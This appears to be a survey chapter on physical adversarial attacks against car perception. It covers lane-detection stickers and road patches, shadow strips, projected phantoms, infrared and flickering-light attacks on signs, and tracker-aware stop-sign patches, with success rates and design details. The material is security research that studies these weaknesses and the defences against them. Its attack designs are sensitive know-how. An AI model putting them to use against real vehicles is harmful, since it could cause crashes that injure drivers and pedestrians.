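V_lane is the total brightness of the false line in the network's output, and V_mark is the total brightness that the mark adds to the camera image. The score is zero if no false line appears. The researchers did not need to know how the network worked. They tested a group of candidate marks on the car's own software, moved the group towards the best ones so far, and repeated this.

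The search succeeded on all five camera images the researchers tried, though the best scores ranged from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean ground. In one image, a mark that was almost invisible to people produced a clear lane line. The researchers could not precisely control the brightness of a real mark, so they used white stickers on the road. The network detected the false line in both bright and dark conditions as the car approached.

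They then tested the car at a crossroads. With Autosteer on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car swerved 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the oncoming lane without any human input. This shows that a false line could steer a real car, but the paper describes only one such run and gives no success rate.

Jing and colleagues blamed the network's high sensitivity, which is also useful in normal driving. Because lane paint wears away and dirt covers it, a network that accepted only crisp, complete lines would lose the lane on many ordinary roads. A network that needs less evidence misses fewer real lines but accepts more stray marks. The researchers suggested rejecting lines much smaller than normal lane lines, but a strict version of that rule would also reject some worn ones.

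They also argued that a driver would not have time to react, because they calculated that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, while drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to an unexpected event. But the real swerve must have taken longer, so an alert driver would have had more time than the paper suggests. A car at 40 km/h could move that far sideways in 0.918 seconds only if it were already pointing about 30 degrees across the road. Starting from straight ahead, it would need a steady sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

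Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer. The company again stressed that the driver should stay fully attentive, and it mentioned no plan to fix the weakness.

### Dirty Road Patch

Both Tesla tests used an intersection, where there were no painted lines to conflict with the stickers. Sato and colleagues wanted to attack lane-keeping on roads with clear lane lines, where it is meant to work. They also required that the car leave its lane before an average driver could react.

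Dirty Road Patch, a white-box attack, uses a large printed sheet that looks like a stained road repair. The real lane lines remain visible on it, and the printed stains are always dimmer than the lines.

The researchers could not optimise the steering angle directly, because the controller's calculations do not provide the gradients that such a search needs. They bent the planned path instead. For an attack to the left, they looked for the pattern δ that maximises

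Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d) − λ‖δ‖

where ρₜ′(d) is the slope of the planned path at distance d in image t, and the second term penalises conspicuous stains. To link the images together, they started with a recording of a normal drive. They drew the patch into the first image, ran OpenPilot on it and used a simple model of the car's motion to work out where its steering would take the car. Next, they shifted and rotated the following image to match the new position, and continued in this way to the end of the recording. They then adjusted the pattern and repeated the whole process, often enough for the simulated car to leave its lane.

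The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half from highways and half from local roads. The researchers tried to steer the car left and then right in each clip, which made 80 scenarios. With the faintest stains, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of them and took 0.90 seconds on average. With two versions that were easier to see, it always succeeded and took an average of 0.89 seconds.

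Linking the images made a large difference. The researchers compared their method with expectation over transformation, which uses random views that do not account for the car's steering. They also tried drawing false white lane lines.

| Method | Success with a 12-metre patch | Success with a 36-metre patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | 66% | 100% |
| Random views of a single image | 0% | 50% |
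| Drawn white lines | 2.5% | 54% |

The bottom row suggests that short stickers like Keen Security Lab's would rarely work on a road with clear lane lines. A reliable attack there needed a patch about as long as three buses, which is much harder to lay unnoticed than a few stickers.

The researchers in this study tested different parts of the attack separately and did not drive a car over a full-size patch, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage on their car below 28 mph.

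| Test | What was real | What was simulated or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Road images and OpenPilot's software | The patch and the car's movement | The car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
| Paper road at one-twelfth scale | The printed patch and OpenPilot's camera | The car and its movement | OpenPilot called for 24.5° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
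| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software | The road, the patch and the car | The car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | The car, its movement and its safety features | The patch, whose effect the researchers fed into the software | The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

Later papers often cite the result without these details. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, for example, credits the study with showing that road patches can cause lane departures within a driver's reaction time. Each part of that claim has support, but from a separate test.

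The Camry runs still show how the car's other safety features responded. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never came on. Sato and colleagues suggested that Toyota had set the brakes to act only when a crash was almost certain. The cardboard may also have contributed, since it reflects radar poorly and a real barrier or truck would be easier to detect.

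The results may not extend to other systems. Patches computed for one version of OpenPilot's network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, but Sato and colleagues could not test the software of Tesla or General Motors.

### Beating the driver's reaction time

The highway simulation illustrates the time limit. Sato and colleagues assumed a lane 3.6 metres wide and a car about 2.13 metres wide including mirrors, which leaves a centred car (3.6 − 2.13)/2 = 0.735 metres on each side. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), the simulated car hit the barrier at the edge of its lane after 0.97 seconds, or about 28 metres.

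The researchers assumed that the driver would take 2.5 seconds to react, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to begin to act. The car would travel about 73 metres in that time. If there were no barrier and the car kept drifting at an average of 0.735/0.97 ≈ 0.76 metres per second, it would be 1.9 metres off centre when the driver began to steer, with more than half of it in the next lane.

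Whether the driver can react in time depends partly on the reaction time assumed. With the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that Jing and colleagues cited, the car in the highway attack would still leave its lane before the driver reacted, but by less than half a second. In the local-road simulation, the car hit the truck after 1.36 seconds, so a driver would have begun to steer just before the impact. The 2.5-second figure is for braking in ordinary driving, and Sato and colleagues expected people who were only supervising to be slower. Even if the car leaves its lane before the driver reacts, the driver may still be able to steer back if the next lane is empty.

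A driver who recognised the patch as a danger could act before it had any effect. In an online survey, the researchers showed 100 people pictures of the approach and asked whether they would take over. Fewer than 20% said they would at 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, even with the most visible stains. Fewer than 15% said so for the two fainter versions, about the same as for a clean road repair. Most people apparently saw no reason to distrust a stained road, though they were looking at still pictures rather than sitting in a moving car.

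Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added a simulated driver to a newer version of OpenPilot. They fed a steering error directly into the software instead of using a patch, so their results cannot show whether a patch would still fool the newer network. Without any intervention, every run ended in an accident, which for this attack meant leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside.

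| Driver's reaction time | Accidents prevented by the driver |
|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 78% |
| 1.5 seconds | 56% |
| 2.5 seconds | 48% |
| 3.5 seconds | 40% |

A driver with the reaction time that Sato and colleagues assumed therefore prevented almost half of the accidents. Part of the reason may be that the error was milder, equivalent to at most 10 degrees of steering, compared with more than 24 for the printed patch on the paper road. The simulated driver also began reacting when the car came within half a metre of a lane line, before it left the lane.

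Automatic emergency braking alone prevented about 41% of the accidents, although it is designed to avoid obstacles ahead. All of these runs had another vehicle in front, and the brakes sometimes stopped the car before it could leave the lane. On a surface with a quarter of the normal grip, the driver, emergency braking and limits on steering commands together prevented only 18%.

### False lines made of sunlight

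Stickers and patches require someone to work on the road itself. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues, 2024) proposes a slotted panel set up on private land beside the road. The panel casts a shadow across the lane, and sunlight passing through the slots forms bright strips that resemble painted lines. Many lane detectors try to remove shadows from an image, but this can leave the bright strips in place.

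The researchers drew 7,979 different strips into road images and tested them on three lane-detection networks. Longer strips generally worked better. They then ran OpenPilot in a simulator on a left turn, a road with an oncoming car, and a road with a bus stop on the right. A single strip did not cause a crash in any of these situations, because the car misread it but then found its lane again from the kerb or the real markings. The researchers therefore added a second strip.

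With two strips at least 20 metres long, the car failed to make the left turn at every speed from 10 to 60 mph. The other two situations needed longer strips, and the bus-stop attack never worked at 10 mph. Assuming a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, a driver would have had time to intervene in every successful attack at 10 mph, but not in any of the three attacks at 35 mph with strips of 50 metres or more.

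The paper's evidence that drivers would not notice the strips is weak. Sixty people watched videos of a drive and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. The researchers reported a "missed detection rate" of 85% in wet conditions and 80% in clear ones, but also 86% for a clear-weather video with no attack. Their main figure for stealth, 83.6%, is close to the average of all three, so it seems to include the video with no attack.

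The attack also depends on the sun's position and on clear sky, because a cloud would remove the strips. An object at height h casts a shadow of length h/tan(a), where a is the sun's angle above the horizon. For an object 10 metres up, the shadow is 57 metres long when the sun is at 10 degrees and 51 metres at 11 degrees. The sun can climb one degree in about five minutes, so the strips would soon move out of position unless the panel moved too.

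*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), a retitled revision with a 2026 copyright date, adds a test with a real car fitted with a Comma 3X, the device that runs OpenPilot. The strips of light made the car leave its lane and hit a barrier. This test goes further than the Dirty Road Patch study because it combined a physical pattern, a real camera and a moving car. The revision also tested defences. Filtering the images helped little, but tracking lane lines over time rejected 58.5% to 68% of the false ones.

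### What is known about current cars

The tests on the 2018 Tesla software appear to be the main published evidence on how marks on the road affect factory-fitted lane-keeping. Recent studies have mostly used OpenPilot, because its code is public and easy to run in a simulator. They show that the weakness persisted in a product used on public roads, but they do not measure how often the attacks succeed against the systems that large carmakers now sell.

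Some newer driving systems build a small map of the surrounding road as they drive, rather than only finding two lane lines. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a low-cost attack on these systems that uses subtle interference at the roadside. Like the shadow attack, it works without altering the road surface.

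## Projected images, painted illusions and hostile light

Stickers, tape and road patches stay in place, so every passing car encounters them and anyone looking for them can find them. An attacker who uses light can switch it on as one car approaches and off after it passes.

### Phantom people, signs and lanes

The best-known attacks with light come from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) gave the name "phantom" to an image without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. They tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X and on a Mobileye 630, a camera unit that shows the driver warnings and speed limits.

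In the first tests, which the team made public in early 2020, it used a projector to create the phantoms. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that the Tesla braked suddenly for a projected figure of a person and followed projected lane lines towards the oncoming lane. The researchers also projected road signs onto trees and other surfaces, and the Mobileye unit gave the driver a false speed limit. They ran these tests at night because projected images are too faint to show up in daylight.

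A screen produces its own light, so an attack that uses one depends less on darkness. In the second round of tests, the team hid a stop sign in a video advertisement and used a Tesla with HW3, the newest Autopilot hardware at the time. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a Wired article, reports that a sign visible for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye unit. The researchers also wrote a program to find the parts of each video frame where a person would be least likely to notice the sign.

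In one of these runs, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021, *Demo*) stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to represent a digital billboard, then drove towards it on Autopilot. The stop sign appeared in a corner of the advertisement for half a second, and the car stopped in the road. The researchers expected the method to work on a highway billboard too, but a real billboard stands beside the road and is usually much farther from the car. The paper does not give the car's speed or the number of attempts.

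At twenty images a second, 0.42 seconds is about eight images, twice as many as Apollo's tracker needs to create a record. A car with spatial memorization would also keep the phantom sign in memory after the screen returned to the advertisement.

Both companies denied that their products were at fault. According to the researchers, Mobileye said its unit had seen "an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment on the first tests because the researchers had changed the car's settings to switch on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers left that test out of their paper and said the change had not affected the braking for the phantom person or the steering. In 2020 Tesla repeated its argument about attentive drivers, but attention helps less here than with a misread speed limit. A driver who never noticed the phantom has no warning before the car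 brakes, and the main danger then comes from the vehicle behind.

### Why a flat image passes for an object

Object detectors learn from photographs, which are flat images, so ordinary training does not teach them to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one.

A single camera image also gives no direct measure of distance. By the formula s = fL/D, a sign 75 centimetres wide at 30 metres appears as wide in the image as a sign 25 centimetres wide at 10 metres. A small picture on a nearby screen can therefore pass for a full-size sign farther away.

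The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors that could have helped it tell a phantom from a real object. Nassi and colleagues found that when the camera detected a phantom and these sensors did not, the car treated it as real. Nassi described this as a "better safe than sorry" policy and thought the alternative also had a drawback. A car that ignores every object detected by only one sensor will eventually ignore a real one.

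Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-taxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, which carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This was Miller's judgement, and the Ben-Gurion team did not test such a car. His argument is most convincing for an image of a person projected onto the road, where lidar would measure only flat tarmac. It is weaker for a phantom stop sign on a screen, because a real sign is also flat and the screen is a solid object. The software would have to use the distance to work out the sign's true size, or notice that it was part of a larger panel.

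### Paintings that look solid from one spot

Anamorphic street art is a stretched picture painted on the ground that looks like a solid object from one particular place. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) proposes painting a picture of a vehicle this way as an appearing attack. The paper is separate from the Ben-Gurion team's work.

The geometry comes from similar triangles. Suppose a camera at height H should see an object of height h and width w at distance d. The painting must then extend beyond that point by

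L = dh / (H − h)

and its far edge must be wH/(H − h) wide. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a box 0.7 metres high, 1.8 metres wide and 8 metres away, the painting is 8 metres long and 3.6 metres wide at its far edge. An object 1.2 metres high would need a painting 48 metres long and 12.6 metres wide, which is more than three ordinary lanes. As h approaches H, the size becomes infinite, so no painting can imitate a full-size car that reaches the height of the camera. An attacker could paint a smaller car instead, and a detector that takes no account of distance might accept it. The paper does not give the dimensions of its painting.

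Shuvo and Hossain tested their painting only in CARLA, a driving simulator, although one heading in the paper is "Real-World Attack Simulation". They designed the image with the help of YOLO v2, placed it on a virtual road, and counted the frames in which each of four other detectors confidently reported a vehicle. Faster R-CNN reported a vehicle in every frame from 9 metres away, YOLO v5 and SSD from 7 metres, and RetinaNet only at 6 metres. Rain, evening light and darkness shortened the range by about a metre.

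The paper presents this short range as a strength, because the car has only about half a second to respond at 30 to 40 mph. But there is nothing for the car to hit. Suppose a car at 30 mph first detects the painting at 8 metres, spends four images confirming it and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It will still be doing about 24 mph when it reaches the paint, where the illusion ends. The risk is again that someone behind fails to react to the braking. The paper also describes the painting as inconspicuous, but no drivers were shown it. A driver's eyes are close to the camera's position, so the painting might well look solid to the driver too.

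In another simulation, Shuvo and Hossain assumed that cars exchange safety messages by radio and that each deceived car brakes hard and broadcasts an emergency warning. With 120 vehicles, the extra messages raised the peak age of the cars' safety information from 170 to 321 milliseconds. This result depends on the assumption that deceived cars brake, which the CARLA tests did not check because they measured only the detectors' output.

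### Infrared light on signs

People can see the light from a projector or a screen, but they can't see near-infrared light, which many cameras register. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which presents one of the newer infrared attacks on signs, puts the limit of human vision at about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors respond to wavelengths up to 1,000 nanometres. The infrared light appears in their images as red, purple or magenta. A filter can block this light, but carmakers often leave the filter out because it makes the camera worse at night.

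In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used an infrared laser to change how a sign looks to a camera without an infrared filter. The attacker points the laser at the sign, so there is no need to keep it aimed at the camera of a moving car. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026) that laser spots can make a network misread a sign, but cannot make it give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

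Zimmer and colleagues controlled which parts of a sign received infrared light by shining an infrared lamp through a patterned transparent film. They chose the pattern with a computer search that repeatedly queried a sign-reading network and kept the changes that made its output worse. The equipment cost less than $50.

For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a camera without an infrared filter in a car and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. The figures for the stationary camera are the share of ten patterns that worked, and those for the moving car are the share of frames in which the attack worked.

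| Intended error | Stationary camera, outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The networks were research models, and the car did not react to their output. The main camera was an inexpensive hobby model. In an indoor test, nine of ten patterns also worked on the camera model that Baidu recommends for Apollo. Patterns computed for one sign classifier made another misclassify signs in 56% to 77% of digital tests, so an attacker who did not know which network the car used would have a fair chance of causing some error.

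Sunlight restricts the attack far more. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, the level of a very dull day, whereas direct sunlight can exceed 100,000. In digital tests with German signs, the rate at which a stop sign was misclassified as a speed limit sign fell from 69% at 2,000 lux to 15% at 4,000 and about 1% at 5,000. A stronger lamp would let the attack work in brighter light, but the attack seems best suited to dusk, night and deep shade.

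### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image one row of pixels after another, from top to bottom. If a lamp shining on a sign changes colour during this time, different rows record different colours and the image has stripes across it. The flicker can be too fast for people to notice, so the lamp looks ordinary to them.

Row number v collects light in proportion to

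∫ [A + B(t)] dt, from t = vr to t = vr + e

where A is the surrounding light, B(t) is the light from the lamp, r is the delay between rows and e is the exposure time. A short exposure gives each row its own brief sample of the flicker. A long one makes neighbouring rows collect almost the same light, which smears the stripes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect to build an attack called GhostStripe. They had to synchronise the lamp with the camera, because even a slight mismatch makes the stripes roll up or down the sign and the network's classification keeps changing. The timing also had to account for the sign moving and growing in the image as the car approaches. In their tests, unsynchronised flicker caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong classifications were rarely the same.

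One version of GhostStripe tracks the car from the roadside and adjusts the lamp as the car approaches. This keeps the stripes fairly steady but does not let the attacker choose which wrong label results. A more precise version also requires a sensor on the power cable of the car's camera to detect when each image begins. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest mechanic could install one.

They tested both versions in daytime with Apollo's recommended camera in a moving car. At about 10 km/h, the simpler version made a research classifier misclassify a stop sign in 81.5% of frames on average. The version with the sensor made it classify the stop sign as a priority road sign in 83.2% of frames. The best runs reached 94% and 97%. Results were not clearly different at 20 and 30 km/h. The detector still found the sign every time, and no driving system acted on the classifier's label.

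These figures depend on a short exposure. Apollo's camera takes 30 microseconds to move from one row to the next, so a 1-millisecond exposure overlaps about 33 rows and a 4-millisecond exposure overlaps about 133. A sign 75 centimetres high at 20 metres fills only about 150 rows, too few for distinct stripes at the longer exposure. In the laboratory, attempts to produce a chosen label with the 4-millisecond exposure failed at every distance. Guo and colleagues argue that automated cars need short exposures to avoid motion blur. That is reasonable in daylight, but a camera may need longer exposures at night.

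### Pulses against high-dynamic-range cameras

A car's camera often has to record a dark road and bright headlights in the same image. Many cameras do this by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them, a method called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The merging works properly only if the light stays the same across all the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break that condition by aiming rapid pulses of light at the camera. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one. The exposures then conflict, and the merged image can come out too bright, short of contrast or, despite the added light, too dark. The attacker does not need to know how the camera merges its exposures or what software uses the image.

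In laboratory tests from 2 metres away, the effect varied widely between cameras. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of equal brightness, as were a third of those from a home security camera. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter images. With a camera that was not using HDR, 27% of frames were at least 50% darker than under the steady light, so HDR merging does not cause all of the disturbance.

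The one test with a car used a parked car with a Comma 3X running OpenPilot. The lamp stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way. With the pulses on, it showed neither. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the pulses. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them.

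Domeke and colleagues state that this result does not establish a failure of object detection, planning or vehicle control. They could not see inside OpenPilot, so the missing path may mean that it had stopped detecting the road or only that it had stopped outputting a plan. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance a car covers in three-quarters of a second at 30 mph. In daylight, it was very small even at close range. Cameras that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment should not have this weakness.

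### Few traces, but more to arrange

The Ben-Gurion researchers see the lack of evidence as the main advantage of phantom attacks. Unlike a sticker, which the police can photograph afterward, a projection disappears and a hacked billboard goes back to its advertisement. The attacker may not have to be nearby. This could make it hard to explain why a car braked. But anything that misleads a camera has to appear in its images, so if the car keeps a recording, it may show the phantom or the purple patches on the sign.

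Light also lets an attacker target a particular car, whereas stickers affect any vulnerable car that passes. The more precise version of GhostStripe works only on the car where the attacker has hidden a sensor, and other drivers see an ordinary-looking lamp.

The drawback is that these attacks depend on many more conditions at the time. McAfee needed only a strip of tape, which would have kept working for as long as it stayed on the sign. A lamp or projector needs power, a clear line of sight, someone to aim it, and suitable conditions. Infrared light and projected images need dim surroundings, while GhostStripe needs enough light for short exposures. An attack that someone has to set up each time will also reach far fewer cars. A hacked billboard is the exception, since it already has power and faces traffic, and one break-in could affect everyone who drives past.

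Among these demonstrations, only the phantom attacks made a production car brake or steer. Those tests used Tesla hardware from 2020 or earlier.

### Flashing lights without an attacker

Light can also disrupt perception when nobody intends it to. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran four publicly available object detectors on the recordings.

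With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Tesla's recording showed a car was above 90%. With the lights on, three detectors' confidence repeatedly dropped below 40%. In one pair of frames, confidence was 98% with the lights off and 3% with them on. The researchers traced the drops to flare, stray light that scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the image. In a separate test, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rate.

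The effect depended on the lights and on how dark the surroundings were. One detector hardly ever lost the car with a blue set of lights, but with a red and blue set its confidence was below 40% in a fifth of the frames. In another test, the same detector's lowest score was 95% in bright daylight and 59% in complete darkness.

Feldman and colleagues also added three trackers, and none made up for the missed detections. The slow flashing of the lights may be part of the reason. If the lights hid the car for half of each flash cycle, the car would go undetected in about eight images in a row from a camera taking twenty a second, enough for Apollo's tracker to delete it.

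The researchers began this work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause of the crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors or to recordings of the crashes, so they could not establish whether flare contributed. They also could not explain why the cars' radar had not prevented the collisions.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla said that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment, although police cars and ambulances use flashing lights on public roads every night.

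## From a misread frame to a wrong driving decision

Most tests of altered signs did not include a car that could react to the detector's errors. To learn whether a car would run an altered stop sign, researchers have to connect the detector to a tracker, a planner and brakes, or test the sign on a complete car.

### How a tracker fills the gaps

To bridge missed detections, a tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object on its list. When a new frame arrives, it first predicts where the object should be by now:

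predicted position = last position + velocity × time since the last frame

The tracker then looks for a detected box that overlaps the prediction. If it finds one, it corrects the stored position and velocity. Otherwise, it keeps the prediction and moves on to the next frame. The planner can therefore keep reacting to a stop sign that the detector has missed in several recent frames.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind FTE, worked out what this means for a hiding attack. They used settings that earlier research had recommended for a camera running at 30 frames a second, under which the tracker opens a record after six detections in a row and deletes it after 60 misses in a row. To erase an object already on the list, an attacker then has to hide it in every frame for two seconds. The researchers calculated that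 this takes a success rate of more than 98% per frame, which no published attack had reached.

If success in each frame were independent of the others, even an attack that works in 98% of frames would succeed in 60 consecutive frames only 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). An attack that works in 90% of frames would do so about once in 550 attempts.

The outcome depends heavily on the tracker, though. Apollo deletes a record after six misses instead of 60, and the same 90% attack would succeed in six frames in a row more than half the time. The attacker's task is easier if the attack already works when the sign first comes into range, because the tracker may then never open a record to erase.

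Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker's predictions with a patch that moves the box around a car slightly to one side instead of erasing it. The tracker matches the shifted box to the car's record and calculates a sideways velocity. Its next predictions drift away from the real car, so correct detections no longer overlap them. The tracker then keeps the false record for up to two seconds, and it needs six new detections of the real car before it tracks that car again.

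In 20 video clips, three altered frames were almost always enough for this, while erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. The researchers edited the clips digitally and did not print a patch or drive a car. The more worrying use is probably making a parked car seem to pull out, because an approaching car, which covers 27 metres in two seconds at 30 mph, might brake hard. If a real car disappears from the list for a fifth of a second, the car behind it travels less than 3 metres in that time at that speed.

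### Stop signs in a complete driving system

A stop sign is a good test case because the car either stops at the line or does not. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, reported early results in which neither the RP2 nor the FTE attack changed how a complete driving system behaved at ordinary speeds. The group's full 2023 study added SIB.

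For that study, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with the three kinds of alteration, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4. They split this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each band. They then used a driving simulator that normally gives the car the correct position of every stop sign, and made it drop the sign at random at the miss rate for that distance. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames in one band, the simulated car lost the sign in 60% of frames at that distance.

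The car also used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the type of speed controller that OpenPilot uses. It made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs.

| Attack | Detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign (average over all distances) | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
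| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

At 30 mph, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car crosses those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, long enough for about seven frames. At that rate, YOLO v3 should detect the sign in six of them, and four detections in a row are enough for Apollo's tracker. Nearly all of the attack's successes came from farther away, where the car did not yet need to detect the sign.

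Most of the 71% for RP2 reflects the short range of an old detector, YOLO v2. The figure is a plain average over the nine distance bands, and five of those lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 cannot find an ordinary sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The alteration reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter at 30 mph.

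The row of zeros also depends on some of the researchers' choices, such as assuming that the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When they repeated FTE's attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's.

The particular print matters too. For SIB, the team used pictures that the attack's inventors had sent them. In their later work on production cars, Wang and colleagues made their own version of SIB, which hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. They did not test that version in the driving simulator, but a car at 30 mph that relied on YOLO v3 would have had little chance of detecting the sign in time.

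### An attack designed around the brakes

In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues then examined whether an attacker could do better by taking the tracker and the brakes into account. An attacker can add their redesign, SysAdv, to an existing method such as RP2 or FTE. It mainly changes the sign sizes for which the computer optimises the pattern.

Older methods use every size in some range equally often, but a car does not. The sign's width in the image, s = fL/D, grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly at the end. For a car at constant speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second, the number of frames F changes with the sign's size as

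dF/ds = ηfL / (vs²)

Because s² is in the denominator, the camera takes a quarter as many frames when the sign is about 100 pixels wide as when it is about 50. SysAdv uses each size in proportion to the number of frames the camera takes at that size.

It also leaves out the sizes at which the sign appears inside the braking distance and beyond the detector's normal range, because these cannot affect the outcome. A narrower range helps because a pattern made to work at every size tends to work less well at most of them. In one simulated comparison, RP2 hid the sign in 70.5% of frames when the researchers computed the pattern for small sizes only, and in 51.9% when they included large ones.

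The table shows how often the car ran the sign before and after the redesign.

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is around 70 percentage points, so the earlier results of zero did not prove that the car was safe. Those attacks failed because nobody had designed them for a car that tracks and brakes.

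The share of missed frames changed much less. For FTE on YOLO v5, the average rose from 41% to 62%, yet the car went from never running the sign at 35 mph to running it every time. This moderate increase in misses was enough to keep the sign off the tracker's list when the car had to brake.

The table omits some combinations because Wang and colleagues included only those in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. This excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. These exclusions seem to conflict with their first set of results, in which the car stopped for ordinary signs at all three speeds with every detector.

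The attack was more effective when the car was moving faster. At 25 mph a car needs only about 10 metres to stop, so the attack has to keep working until the sign is large and detailed in the image. The first SysAdv version of FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car always stopped. The 10% in the table came after a further adjustment to the pattern. At 35 mph the car has to begin braking at about 20 metres, and beyond that distance the attack worked in at least 93% of frames. The car still ran the sign in at least 90% of runs at 35 mph when the researchers tried other tracker settings and gentler braking.

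Unlike the stop-sign attacks, the pedestrian attack led to simulated collisions even without the redesign. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian in a T-shirt with an adversarial patch from earlier research. The car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs with the original patch and 82% with SysAdv. The zero results for stop signs therefore don't show that fooling a detector is harmless in general.

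All of these were white-box attacks on a simulated car that relied on its camera. Wang and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether the attacks would work on a real car.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a SysAdv patch in another simulator while developing a defence. The simulated car starts to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without the defence, it missed more stops at higher speeds. At 40 km/h it missed more than half of them, even after the researchers weakened the patch by moving its brightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings.

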